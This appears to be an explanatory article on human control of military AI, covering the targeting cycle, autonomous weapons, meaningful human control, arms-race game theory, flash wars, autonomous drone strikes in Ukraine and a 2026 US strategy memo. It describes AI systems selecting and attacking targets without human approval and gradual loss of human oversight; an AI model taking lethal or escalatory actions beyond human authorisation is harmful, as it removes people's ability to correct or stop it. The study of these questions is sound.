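# Human control over military AI in targeting, wargaming and nuclear command and control

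## What does human control of a military AI system mean?

Human control of military artificial intelligence (AI) concerns which decisions in war people still make when software does part of the work, and whether they are in a position to make them. Armed forces use AI to search surveillance data for targets, rank those targets and guide weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, assumes a human decision-maker throughout. Whoever plans or orders an attack must tell fighters from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. A machine cannot hold these duties. This principle appears in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on autonomous weapons negotiated in Geneva by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons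 (CCW).

Most of the debate is about targeting, but it also covers planning and nuclear weapons. A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict in which players make decisions and face their consequences. A large language model, the kind of program that chatbots run on, is trained on very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike.

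### One target through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the series of steps armed forces take from finding a target to assessing the strike on it. National doctrines divide it differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result.

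In a hypothetical case, a truck-mounted rocket launcher is hidden in a barn at the edge of a village. In the goal-setting phase, a commander decides that enemy rocket artillery is the top priority this week. Software plays little part in that decision. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support for such higher-level aims more an aspiration than a practice. However, a wargame run with AI might influence the commander's thinking beforehand.

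Staff begin using the software when they start looking for launchers. One program detects a vehicle-shaped object in drone footage. Another compares its outline and movements with those of known launchers and identifies it as one. A third ranks it ninth on a list of forty targets. A fourth recommends a munition and a time to strike, and may also estimate the harm to people nearby. An American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. During the mission, software can follow the launcher if it drives off, guide the missile towards it and, in some weapons, carry out the strike without further human approval. Afterwards, a program can compare images from before and after the strike to estimate the damage.

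The phases overlap and feed back into each other, and the decision to use force can begin well before anyone gives an order to fire. By the time an officer approves the strike on the barn, the earlier steps have determined what the officer sees. The list leaves out any launcher that the detection program missed, and it doesn't include the innocent explanation for a truck that the program flagged.

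### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system sorts data and recommends targets or courses of action, which a person then approves or rejects. An army uses one when software recommends a barn as a target and an officer decides whether to order the strike. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone might circle over a district and attack any vehicle that fits a launcher's profile. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI, and some writers count landmines among them.

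An error leads to harm differently in the two kinds of system. If the software mistakes a milk lorry for a launcher, the drone attacks the lorry unless something stops it. The decision-support system puts the lorry on a list of recommended targets, and the driver is harmed only if a person believes the recommendation and acts on it.

The same machine can fall into both categories. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages it alone. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends on its configuration, rules of engagement and command as well as its hardware. The distinction is even weaker when time is short. If a missile is seconds away, an operator in manual mode has little to go on except the system's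 own track and label, so a human presses the button but adds hardly any assessment of their own.

Negotiators have tried to address this by defining autonomous weapons. A July 2024 draft in Geneva also treated weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" as autonomous, and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed the sentence as a guard against loopholes. By December 2025 the draft no longer contained it. The description that states adopted by consensus in September 2026 covers a combination of weapons and components able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari observes that, read literally, this could include parts of a sensor network merely because they can feed data to such a weapon. On that reading,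 some targeting software would count as a component of an autonomous weapon, regardless of what its makers call it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe a person's place in an automated process in relation to a loop, a cycle of decision and action. A human in the loop must approve each action, like the officer approving the strike on the barn. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it, like a crew watching a Patriot in auto-fire. A human out of the loop plays no part after activation, like someone who launched a drone that has since flown out of radio contact.

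This vocabulary appears in policy, including a 2024 White House rule on AI and decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using it, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, an officer who sends out the circling drone is in the loop of the mission but out of the loop of each attack.

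A more damaging objection is that the terms set no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop, and someone half asleep would also count on paper.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can give a false sense of security, and adds that the person sometimes makes matters worse. For example, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe departure and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches closely and remains responsible, which is a good reason not to measure control by how much a person does by hand. The example applies only partly to targeting, because engineers can specify a safe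 launch in advance, while whether a man beside a barn is a fighter may depend on what he is doing at that moment.

### Three conditions, two cases

DiNapoli prefers the standard of meaningful human control, which requires that a person have the information, time and authority to make a real decision, beyond giving formal approval. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, set out an early version in 2012. He argued that a legitimate decision to kill requires a trained, well-informed person who has time to deliberate and is accountable for the decision. For decision-support systems, Blanchard and Bruun emphasize users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs.

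These can be combined into a working test of human control. The person needs enough information to judge the target itself and not just the system's assessment of it, enough time to use that information, and both the authority and the willingness to refuse. Willingness is easy to overlook, but an officer whose superiors treat every rejection as a delay may never use a veto.

An officer who must approve or reject each name on a ranked list of 200 suspected fighters in an eight-hour shift has under two and a half minutes per name. A shorter list or a second officer would allow more time, but the lack of information is a harder problem. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a system which generates target profiles works from correlations and gives the officer a result without the context that made the data meaningful. That context is legally decisive because a civilian who joins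 the fighting loses protection from attack only while taking part. A score built from phone signals and past movements may not show what the person is doing now.

Villar exempts systems that only display what analysts have gathered and leave the assessment to the officer. Villar argues from principle, without evidence on how officers behave, and the argument probably goes too far where an officer can open the footage behind a score. Blanchard and Bruun see a possible benefit in filtering, since it spares people the raw material and leaves them room for harder thinking. Much therefore depends on whether the underlying evidence is on the screen and whether anyone could read it in two and a half minutes. An officer who cannot see why a name ranks high also has little basis for striking it off the list.

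An operator supervising an automatic air-defence battery has authority and knows roughly what the sensors show, but has almost no time to act. The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rounds. The operator certifies the target, typically in a short window before the gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds. A former operator whom DiNapoli quotes described pressing a button to authorise the whole sequence, close to the limit of human reaction time. Some critics say the human in such an arrangement is out of the loop.

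But a commander may have exercised a good deal of control earlier, by deciding where the gun stands, when the crew switches it on and what it may treat as a target. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS listed such limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, along with a means of deactivating the weapon in time. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegations whether their wording allowed for indirect control, exercised before the system acts, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will.

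How well control in advance works depends on the target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sees significantly less risk in autonomous attacks on things that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks, than on things that are military only through their use. Its example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A mortar round in flight is always a military object, so a battery that shoots down mortar rounds can be under firmer human control, even if its operator has only a few seconds to act, than a target list that an officer has all day to review. An aircraft,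 however, may turn out to be friendly, and air-defence crews have shot down some that were.

### Too much trust and too little

People who have information, time and authority can still use them badly. One reason is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn notes that it can persist even when other evidence contradicts the machine. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when the officer approves a name although the footage shows a man mending a fence. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses something the machine did not flag, as when nobody notices the school beside the barn because no warning appeared.

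Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when the advice is reliable. A gun crew that has had a week of false alarms may not fire at a real rocket. Trusting a machine too much or too little can kill people, so a high rate of refusals shows good judgment only if the refused recommendations were wrong. The December 2025 draft called on states to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but did not address algorithm aversion.

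### The dispute over wording

Governments broadly accept that people must keep some role, but they disagree about what to call it. Campaigners and others who want stricter rules ask for "meaningful human control". American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kahn points out that this phrase covers the full range of systems, and it also allows for cases like the catapult launch. The December 2025 draft in Geneva used "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

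Judgment and control are different. For Villar, judgment is a person's own assessment of whether an attack is lawful in the circumstances, while control means keeping human agency, including the ability to step in in time. The officer with the list may be unable to assess a name, despite being able to veto any of them. The commander of the gun battery may have judged well that morning but be unable to step in now.

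Even the position of the word "human" can therefore matter. During the final session in September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to attach it to both "control" and "judgment". In a United Nations transcript from the hours before adoption, Turkey's delegate referred to the text's wording as "control and human judgment" and said for the record that it does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for compliance with the law, but it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The officer with the list would need explainability and traceability to examine how a score was produced.

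The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, while Austria's insisted that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that the talks will continue until 2028.

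## Why might competition push armed forces to hand decisions to AI?

Even where governments want people to keep a role in decisions to use force, some researchers and former officials think armed forces may hand those decisions to machines, because each will fear losing to a rival that does so first. Their argument has four premises:

1. The side that decides faster tends to win.
2. People are the slowest step in a decision.
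3. A rival may take people out of the process to gain speed.
4. No state can verify that its rival hasn't done so.

If all four hold, each state has a reason to delegate, even if it would prefer that nobody did. Delegating here means handing a machine a decision that a person used to make, or a step that in practice settles that decision.

### Who makes the argument

When he was US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators", after the killer robots of the films, and those machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". In the case Work imagined, machines with worse judgment than human officers win through speed, so an army would have to copy them even though it thought their decisions were worse.

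Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has developed the argument at length, but in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he rejects the term "arms race". One standard definition of an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, against a historical average of 4 to 5 per cent. An outside estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

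Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. One state automates to react faster, and its rival automates to keep up. Neither gains an advantage, and both face wars that are harder for people to control. Some Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions.

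Scharre doesn't treat this outcome as certain. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the shift might take several decades and that armed forces have choices about how they use the technology. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are more certain. They conclude that autonomous weapons are "bound to foment an arms race", with more unstable crises and a greater risk of escalation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race towards human-level AI to have a similar effect, because it would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

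*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states, with no authority above them, build up their strength because they cannot count on help from others, and that AI in weapons and in command and control is becoming essential to that strength. But it calls on states to integrate AI "carefully", and it treats meaningful human control of such systems as a problem with no purely technical solution.

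Competition could also erode human control without anyone deciding to hand it over. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a process in which competition leads people to replace human work with AI step by step, and so lose influence over economies, cultures and states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) includes this process among the military risks that arms control should address.

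Decision-support systems are an obvious place for armed forces to hand decisions to AI. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software can together leave people with little influence over a decision that they formally still make. A headquarters might cut its review of each target from ten minutes to five, and later to one, without changing any rule about who approves a strike.

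### The flash war analogy

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. The idea comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, on top of earlier losses, and recovered almost as quickly. According to US regulators, an investment fund's program was selling a very large block of futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume, with no limit on price. High-speed trading programs bought these contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading in them for five seconds.

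Each program did more or less what its owners designed it to do, and the crash came from how the programs interacted. A similar chain of events at sea might begin when a drone strays towards another country's ship. The ship's system jams the drone. The drone's side has programmed its systems to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so one of its batteries nearby fires at the jammer, and the ship fires back. Every rule looks reasonable on its own, and no officer on either side wanted a battle. The two navies could not have tested beforehand how their systems would interact, because neither would show the other its software.

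War also lacks the protections that limited the damage from the 2010 flash crash. Scharre noted in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that regulators use circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have nothing similar. Two states at war would have to agree to a pause, because no regulator can impose one on both. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades made during the crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

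### A two-state game

A simple game shows how the argument depends on the size of the gains and dangers. The game and its numbers are made up for illustration and don't come from any of the writers above.

States A and B each choose whether to keep human approval or delegate to AI. If both keep it, each scores 0. A state that acts faster than its rival gains *g*, and the rival loses *l*. Each state that delegates also creates a risk of accidents, such as a flash war, which lowers both states' scores by *c*. If only A delegates, A scores *g* − *c* and B scores −*l* − *c*. If both delegate, neither is faster, but each bears both accident risks and scores −2*c*.

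The table gives A's score for three sets of values. B's position is the mirror image.

| | *g* = 3, *c* = 2, *l* = 5 | *g* = 1, *c* = 2, *l* = 5 | *g* = 1, *c* = 2, *l* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A delegates | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Only B delegates | −7 | −7 | −3 |
| Both delegate | −4 | −4 | −4 |

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 5, A scores higher by delegating, whether or not B does. If B keeps human approval, A scores 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping it too. If B delegates, A scores −4 by delegating and −7 by keeping human approval. The same is true for B, so both delegate and score −4, although both would have scored 0 if they had kept human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *g* and *l* are both larger than *c*.

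When the gain falls to 1, A does better to keep human approval as long as B does. Mutual control is now stable, but so is mutual delegation, because a state that returned to human approval while its rival kept delegating would drop from −4 to −7. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Delegating leaves A 1 point worse off if B keeps human approval, but 3 points better off if B delegates, so A does better to delegate if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that B will.

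With a gain and a loss of only 1, the accident risk outweighs both, and A should keep human approval even if B delegates.

Work's question and Altmann and Sauer's conclusion assume that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's view is closer to the case in which both outcomes are stable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he thinks that armed forces have strong reasons to keep control but that fear could override those reasons, and he hopes that measures such as sharing information about accidents would help. Such reassurance makes sense only if mutual control can be stable, because in a prisoner's dilemma a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it.

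### Weapon speed and decision speed

Removing the person from the decision does little to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it when the weapon has far to travel, because that time includes the journey as well as the decision. A missile has to fly to its target, and a warship may need days to get within range. A stock trade, by contrast, is complete a fraction of a second after a program decides to make it.

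A flash war is more plausible in cyber operations, electronic jamming and close-range fighting than between fleets hundreds of kilometres apart, because automatic approval shortens an attack proportionally more when travel time is short. Suppose an officer takes two minutes to approve a strike and software would take two seconds. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second needs 20 minutes to reach a target 300 kilometres away, so automatic approval would shorten the attack from 22 minutes to just over 20, or by about 9 per cent. A small drone flying at 25 metres a second reaches a target one kilometre away in 40 seconds, so automatic approval would cut the attack from 160 seconds to 42. An attack on a computer network involves almost no travel time.

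Horowitz applies similar reasoning to the fear that AI surveillance will let one state destroy another's mobile nuclear missile launchers. The attacker would have to track the launchers simultaneously across what may be a large country, send their positions to its own weapons and wait for those weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers may have moved. Faster software can even give commanders more time to think, for example by recognising a missile launch a minute sooner.

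A missile's travel time makes the attacker's decision less urgent, but it is all the time the defender has. If a ship's crew first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, and it flies at 250 metres a second, they have 100 seconds before it hits. Several missiles may also arrive together from different directions. Scharre points out that navies and armies have had automatic defences for such cases since at least the 1980s. He worries that this small area of machine control will grow until it covers a whole front.

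The number of decisions can also create pressure, even when the weapons are slow. An officer who takes two minutes over each target can review 30 an hour. If software finds 300 an hour, the army must use ten officers, ignore most of the targets, or let the software approve some. Scharre expects swarms of cooperating drones to make this problem worse. Armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, but a swarm of 10,000 drones that coordinated itself would not need those layers.

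A fast exchange could also set off a slower war. If a cyberattack accidentally spread into another state's nuclear warning network, that state might mistake it for preparation for a first strike. Horowitz adds that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war quickly may adopt riskier nuclear plans in advance, such as launching on warning or giving subordinates authority to fire. Leaders could still fear a quick defeat even when physical distance slows the fighting.

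### Does the faster side win?

The belief in speed owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a contest between two decision cycles. Each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, a sequence that armed forces call the OODA loop. A pilot who completes the loop sooner can act while the opponent is still responding to a situation that has already changed.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) objects that the popular version of the OODA loop leaves out most of what Boyd wrote about orientation, the experience and culture through which people make sense of what they observe. Someone who misreads the situation and hurries through the loop only takes the wrong action sooner. The article also cites critics who find the model useful for air-to-air combat but of little use in nuclear crises or insurgencies.

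In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a similar conclusion from economics. They argue that a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in drone footage is a rocket launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. A program may put the chance that a truck is a launcher at 80 per cent, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to justify a strike when there is a school next door. Machine learning makes prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them, and so they expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people.

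They also doubt that commercial success will carry over to war. Online businesses have stable rules, shared technical standards and millions of similar transactions to learn from. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay goes through eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples and clear feedback. It should not depend on long chains of common-sense reasoning, detailed explanations or physical skill. It should tolerate some error, and what the machine learns should not change quickly.

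War fails most of these conditions. Lindsay thinks it comes closest to meeting the one on tolerance of error, though not in a nuclear operation or a hostage rescue. The condition about change is a particular problem for the competition argument, because if AI makes wars faster, the situations it learned from will also go out of date sooner. The enemy will also try to corrupt the data or move the fighting to places and targets that are new to the system.

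Lindsay revives a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned defence against ballistic missiles. Parnas pointed out that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A war against incoming missiles would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

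In terms of the game, these critics think *g* and *l* are smaller, and *c* larger, than enthusiasts believe. If they are right about all three, a state should keep people making decisions even when its rival hands them to AI. Lindsay expects AI to be most useful in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, where military work most resembles civilian work.

Part of this critique is now out of date. In 2023 Lindsay described the AI then getting attention as automated prediction and called artificial general intelligence science fiction. By 2026 Rendall and colleagues could cite the crucial role that AI coding agents, programs that carry out programming tasks themselves, played in developing AI. The point about values holds up better. A capable system might predict what its commander would choose, but somebody still has to decide what the attack is worth and what harm is acceptable.

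Goldfarb and Lindsay also don't fully answer Work, because he had already assumed that the machines would decide badly. If a poor decision made in time beats a good one made too late, armed forces face pressure to hand decisions to AI even if it lacks judgment. That condition seems most likely to hold in narrow tasks such as shooting down missiles, where delay is fatal and designers can simulate many cases. The argument is much less convincing for a campaign or a diplomatic crisis, where a mistake could start a war and a side seldom loses by taking an extra hour to decide.

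### Do commanders want weapons they cannot predict?

Armed forces and political leaders have their own reasons to keep control. Horowitz stresses that armed forces want their systems to work, and a program that may fail on unfamiliar data does not work well. Doubts about whether anyone can fully validate such software are a key obstacle to adopting it in the US military. Political leaders don't like to limit their options in a crisis. Scharre gives the example of an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. A human officer can interpret such a vague order sensibly, but Scharre isn't sure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

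Scharre also explains why this caution may give way. Armed forces accept a level of accidents that few civilian organisations would. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members and accounted for nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the services. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, killed 30 service members. Short of time, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

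The Osprey shows that budget pressure can lead armed forces to field equipment before they understand it. It is weaker evidence that they would let AI decide when to fire. An aircraft accident kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but a weapon that fires at the wrong ship could draw a country into a war, so a commander might accept the risk of an accident but not of a mistaken attack.

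Peacetime attitudes to military AI may not last. Scharre recalls that cavalry officers had little enthusiasm for tanks, and he thinks that what works on the battlefield will decide what armed forces adopt. On this view, how armies behave in war, as in Ukraine, is better evidence of how they will use AI than what generals say in advance.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) find it plausible but "highly conditional" that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war would push the parties to deploy unsafe AI. The pressure depends on how much speed and capability an armed force would have to give up for safety, and on whether that loss heavily outweighs its preference for reliable and predictable systems. This is close to asking whether *g* is larger than *c*, and the answer probably differs between a missile defence battery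 and a weapon that is used to find and attack people in a town.

### What states believe about each other

A state that wants to keep people in control has to guess whether its rival is doing the same. From outside, an air-defence battery looks the same in manual and automatic mode, and its crew can switch between them. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.

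If a rival's battery returns fire within half a second of an attack, no person approved the shot. But that evidence comes only after the shooting has started, and a slow response doesn't show that a person approved it, because engineers can programme a delay. Unless rivals find some way to reassure each other, each will act on its own estimate of whether the other will delegate. When both outcomes of the game are stable, a state will delegate once it puts that chance at just over one in four.

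States can also be wrong about the technology. Horowitz describes "hype periods", when people overestimate a new invention, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. During a hype period, leaders may see a gain of 3 where the real gain is 1, and so act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they aren't. Lindsay gives a reason to expect this mistake, which is that defence contractors and the armed services can benefit from overselling AI, while few outsiders can check their claims.

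Leaders can also overestimate the harm from accidents. If leaders facing the prisoner's dilemma in the table came to see accidents as twice as bad, with *c* at 4, mutual control would become stable. A frightening accident during an exercise might bring this about without a treaty.

Horowitz has held a mixed view for some years. His *When Speed Kills* (2019) examined how greater speed and reduced human control could affect deterrence and escalation, and stressed how uncertain the capabilities of military AI were. At a seminar reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he observed that fighting at machine speed can bring faster victory but also faster defeat. The prospect of a quick defeat can push a state to automate, but the risk that its own machines might cause one is a reason for caution.

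Horowitz suggests in his 2026 article that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has little reason to risk using unproven automation, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more, and may even consider automating part of its nuclear response. Horowitz offers this as a theory because there is hardly any evidence yet on how states put modern AI into nuclear systems.

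The game gives a similar result for any state that fears defeat. If A lost 9 points instead of 5 by being outpaced, with *g* at 1 and *c* at 2, it would delegate if it thought the chance that B had delegated was above one in eight.

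## Have armed forces under pressure given up human control?

In the two-state game, a state that fears defeat delegates sooner than one that doesn't. Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale invasion by a larger neighbour since February 2022, so if competition forces armies to hand decisions to machines, it should have done so there by now. Both sides have tried drones that pick their own targets, but humans still fly most drones. The United States is in far less danger than Ukraine, yet in 2026 its government ordered its forces to adopt AI at wartime speed and blacklisted a supplier that refused to let them use its model in fully autonomous weapons.

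### How jamming cuts off the pilot

The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, and once the noise at the drone's antenna is much stronger than the pilot's signal, the commands no longer get through. The defender has an advantage near the target, because radio power falls with the square of the distance and armies put jammers next to whatever they want to protect. When a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the noise it receives is 400 times as strong as the commands.

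Engineers can respond by moving the pilot's tasks onto the drone, starting with navigation. Satellite positioning is easy to jam too, so the drone holds its course without any signal by comparing the ground below with stored terrain images, and a person still picks the target.

Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of the flight. While the video still works, the pilot marks a target vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone towards it until impact. At 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, and the pilot can't call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target in that time.

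The pilot can only mark a target that comes into view before the link fails. If the jamming starts several kilometres out, or the target lies beyond radio range, the army has to give up the strike or send a drone that chooses its own target, using software to recognise a type such as a tank and attack one it finds. Jamming does not always force an army to let the machine choose, because both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

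Armed forces have a strong incentive to do without the radio link. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range. By that estimate, if on-board software turned a third of those failures into hits, the number of hits per 100 drones would rise from at most 10 to at most 40. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target by themselves once they had locked on to it. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the Russian and Ukrainian armies have used machine vision at scale only in this final stage.

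### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones had no video feed or other link, and that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test.

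Operators chose the area and the moment of launch, and the drones found and attacked whatever was there. That makes them autonomous weapons by almost any definition. It is less clear how much the software decided. A drone with orders to attack everything has to detect people and vehicles, but it doesn't have to tell a soldier from a medic, or someone fighting from someone surrendering. Any protection for civilians came from the operators choosing an area where they expected to find none.

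The evidence is thin and comes from a man who makes drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes the occasion on which he spoke as a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, reports the developers' statement that the area afterwards contained wrecked equipment and dead soldiers. But other weapons at the front could have killed the soldiers, and without video nobody can check what the drones recognised before they struck.

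### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Nobody appears to have been steering it, according to Meduza's summary of an investigation by The New York Times. The drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six flew without transmitting any radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and the code that showed which targets it could recognise.

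People had decided much more than at Bakhmut. They made the choice that put civilians in most danger, which was to attack a petrol station in a city, and they sent the drone to a particular one. The software only had to pick an object there, and it reportedly picked a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone never reached the tank because it failed to get round a building, and it blew up nearby. The explosion killed three people. A piloted drone can also miss, but a pilot with a working video link might have seen people sheltering there and turned away.

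This evidence is better than the evidence for Bakhmut, though it comes mostly from officials and experts on one side of the war. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Jamming alone doesn't explain why the drone used target recognition. A petrol station doesn't move, so a drone that can find its way there from terrain images could fly into a fixed point without recognising anything. Recognition presumably made a damaging hit more likely.

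### What Ukraine says and what it is building

Ukraine's stated policy is that people keep control over final decisions. But in March 2026, according to Dasdan, its defence ministry opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models, with the declared aim of making drones and other combat systems more autonomous as it competes with Russia in technology. The market for such data is also growing. Сизов reports that Enabled Intelligence, a start-up in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to the library it offers military AI developers.

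Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has also said that Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Whether they break the policy depends on what "final decision" means. If sending a drone into an area counts as one, even the Bakhmut test complied, and the policy rules out very little. If a person has to approve each target, the Crimean tests break it.

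Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when a drone flies without a communications link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. That leaves only the choices made before launch for judging who was responsible.

Neither army has switched entirely to such weapons. In November 2026, Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* described autonomous weapons of this kind as not yet in widespread use.

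### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war (formerly secretary of defense), signed a strategy memorandum that turns much of the competition argument into orders. In it, the Department of War (2026) treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Staff must treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a system does what people intend. In terms of the game, Hegseth asserted that *g* is larger than *c* without estimating either.

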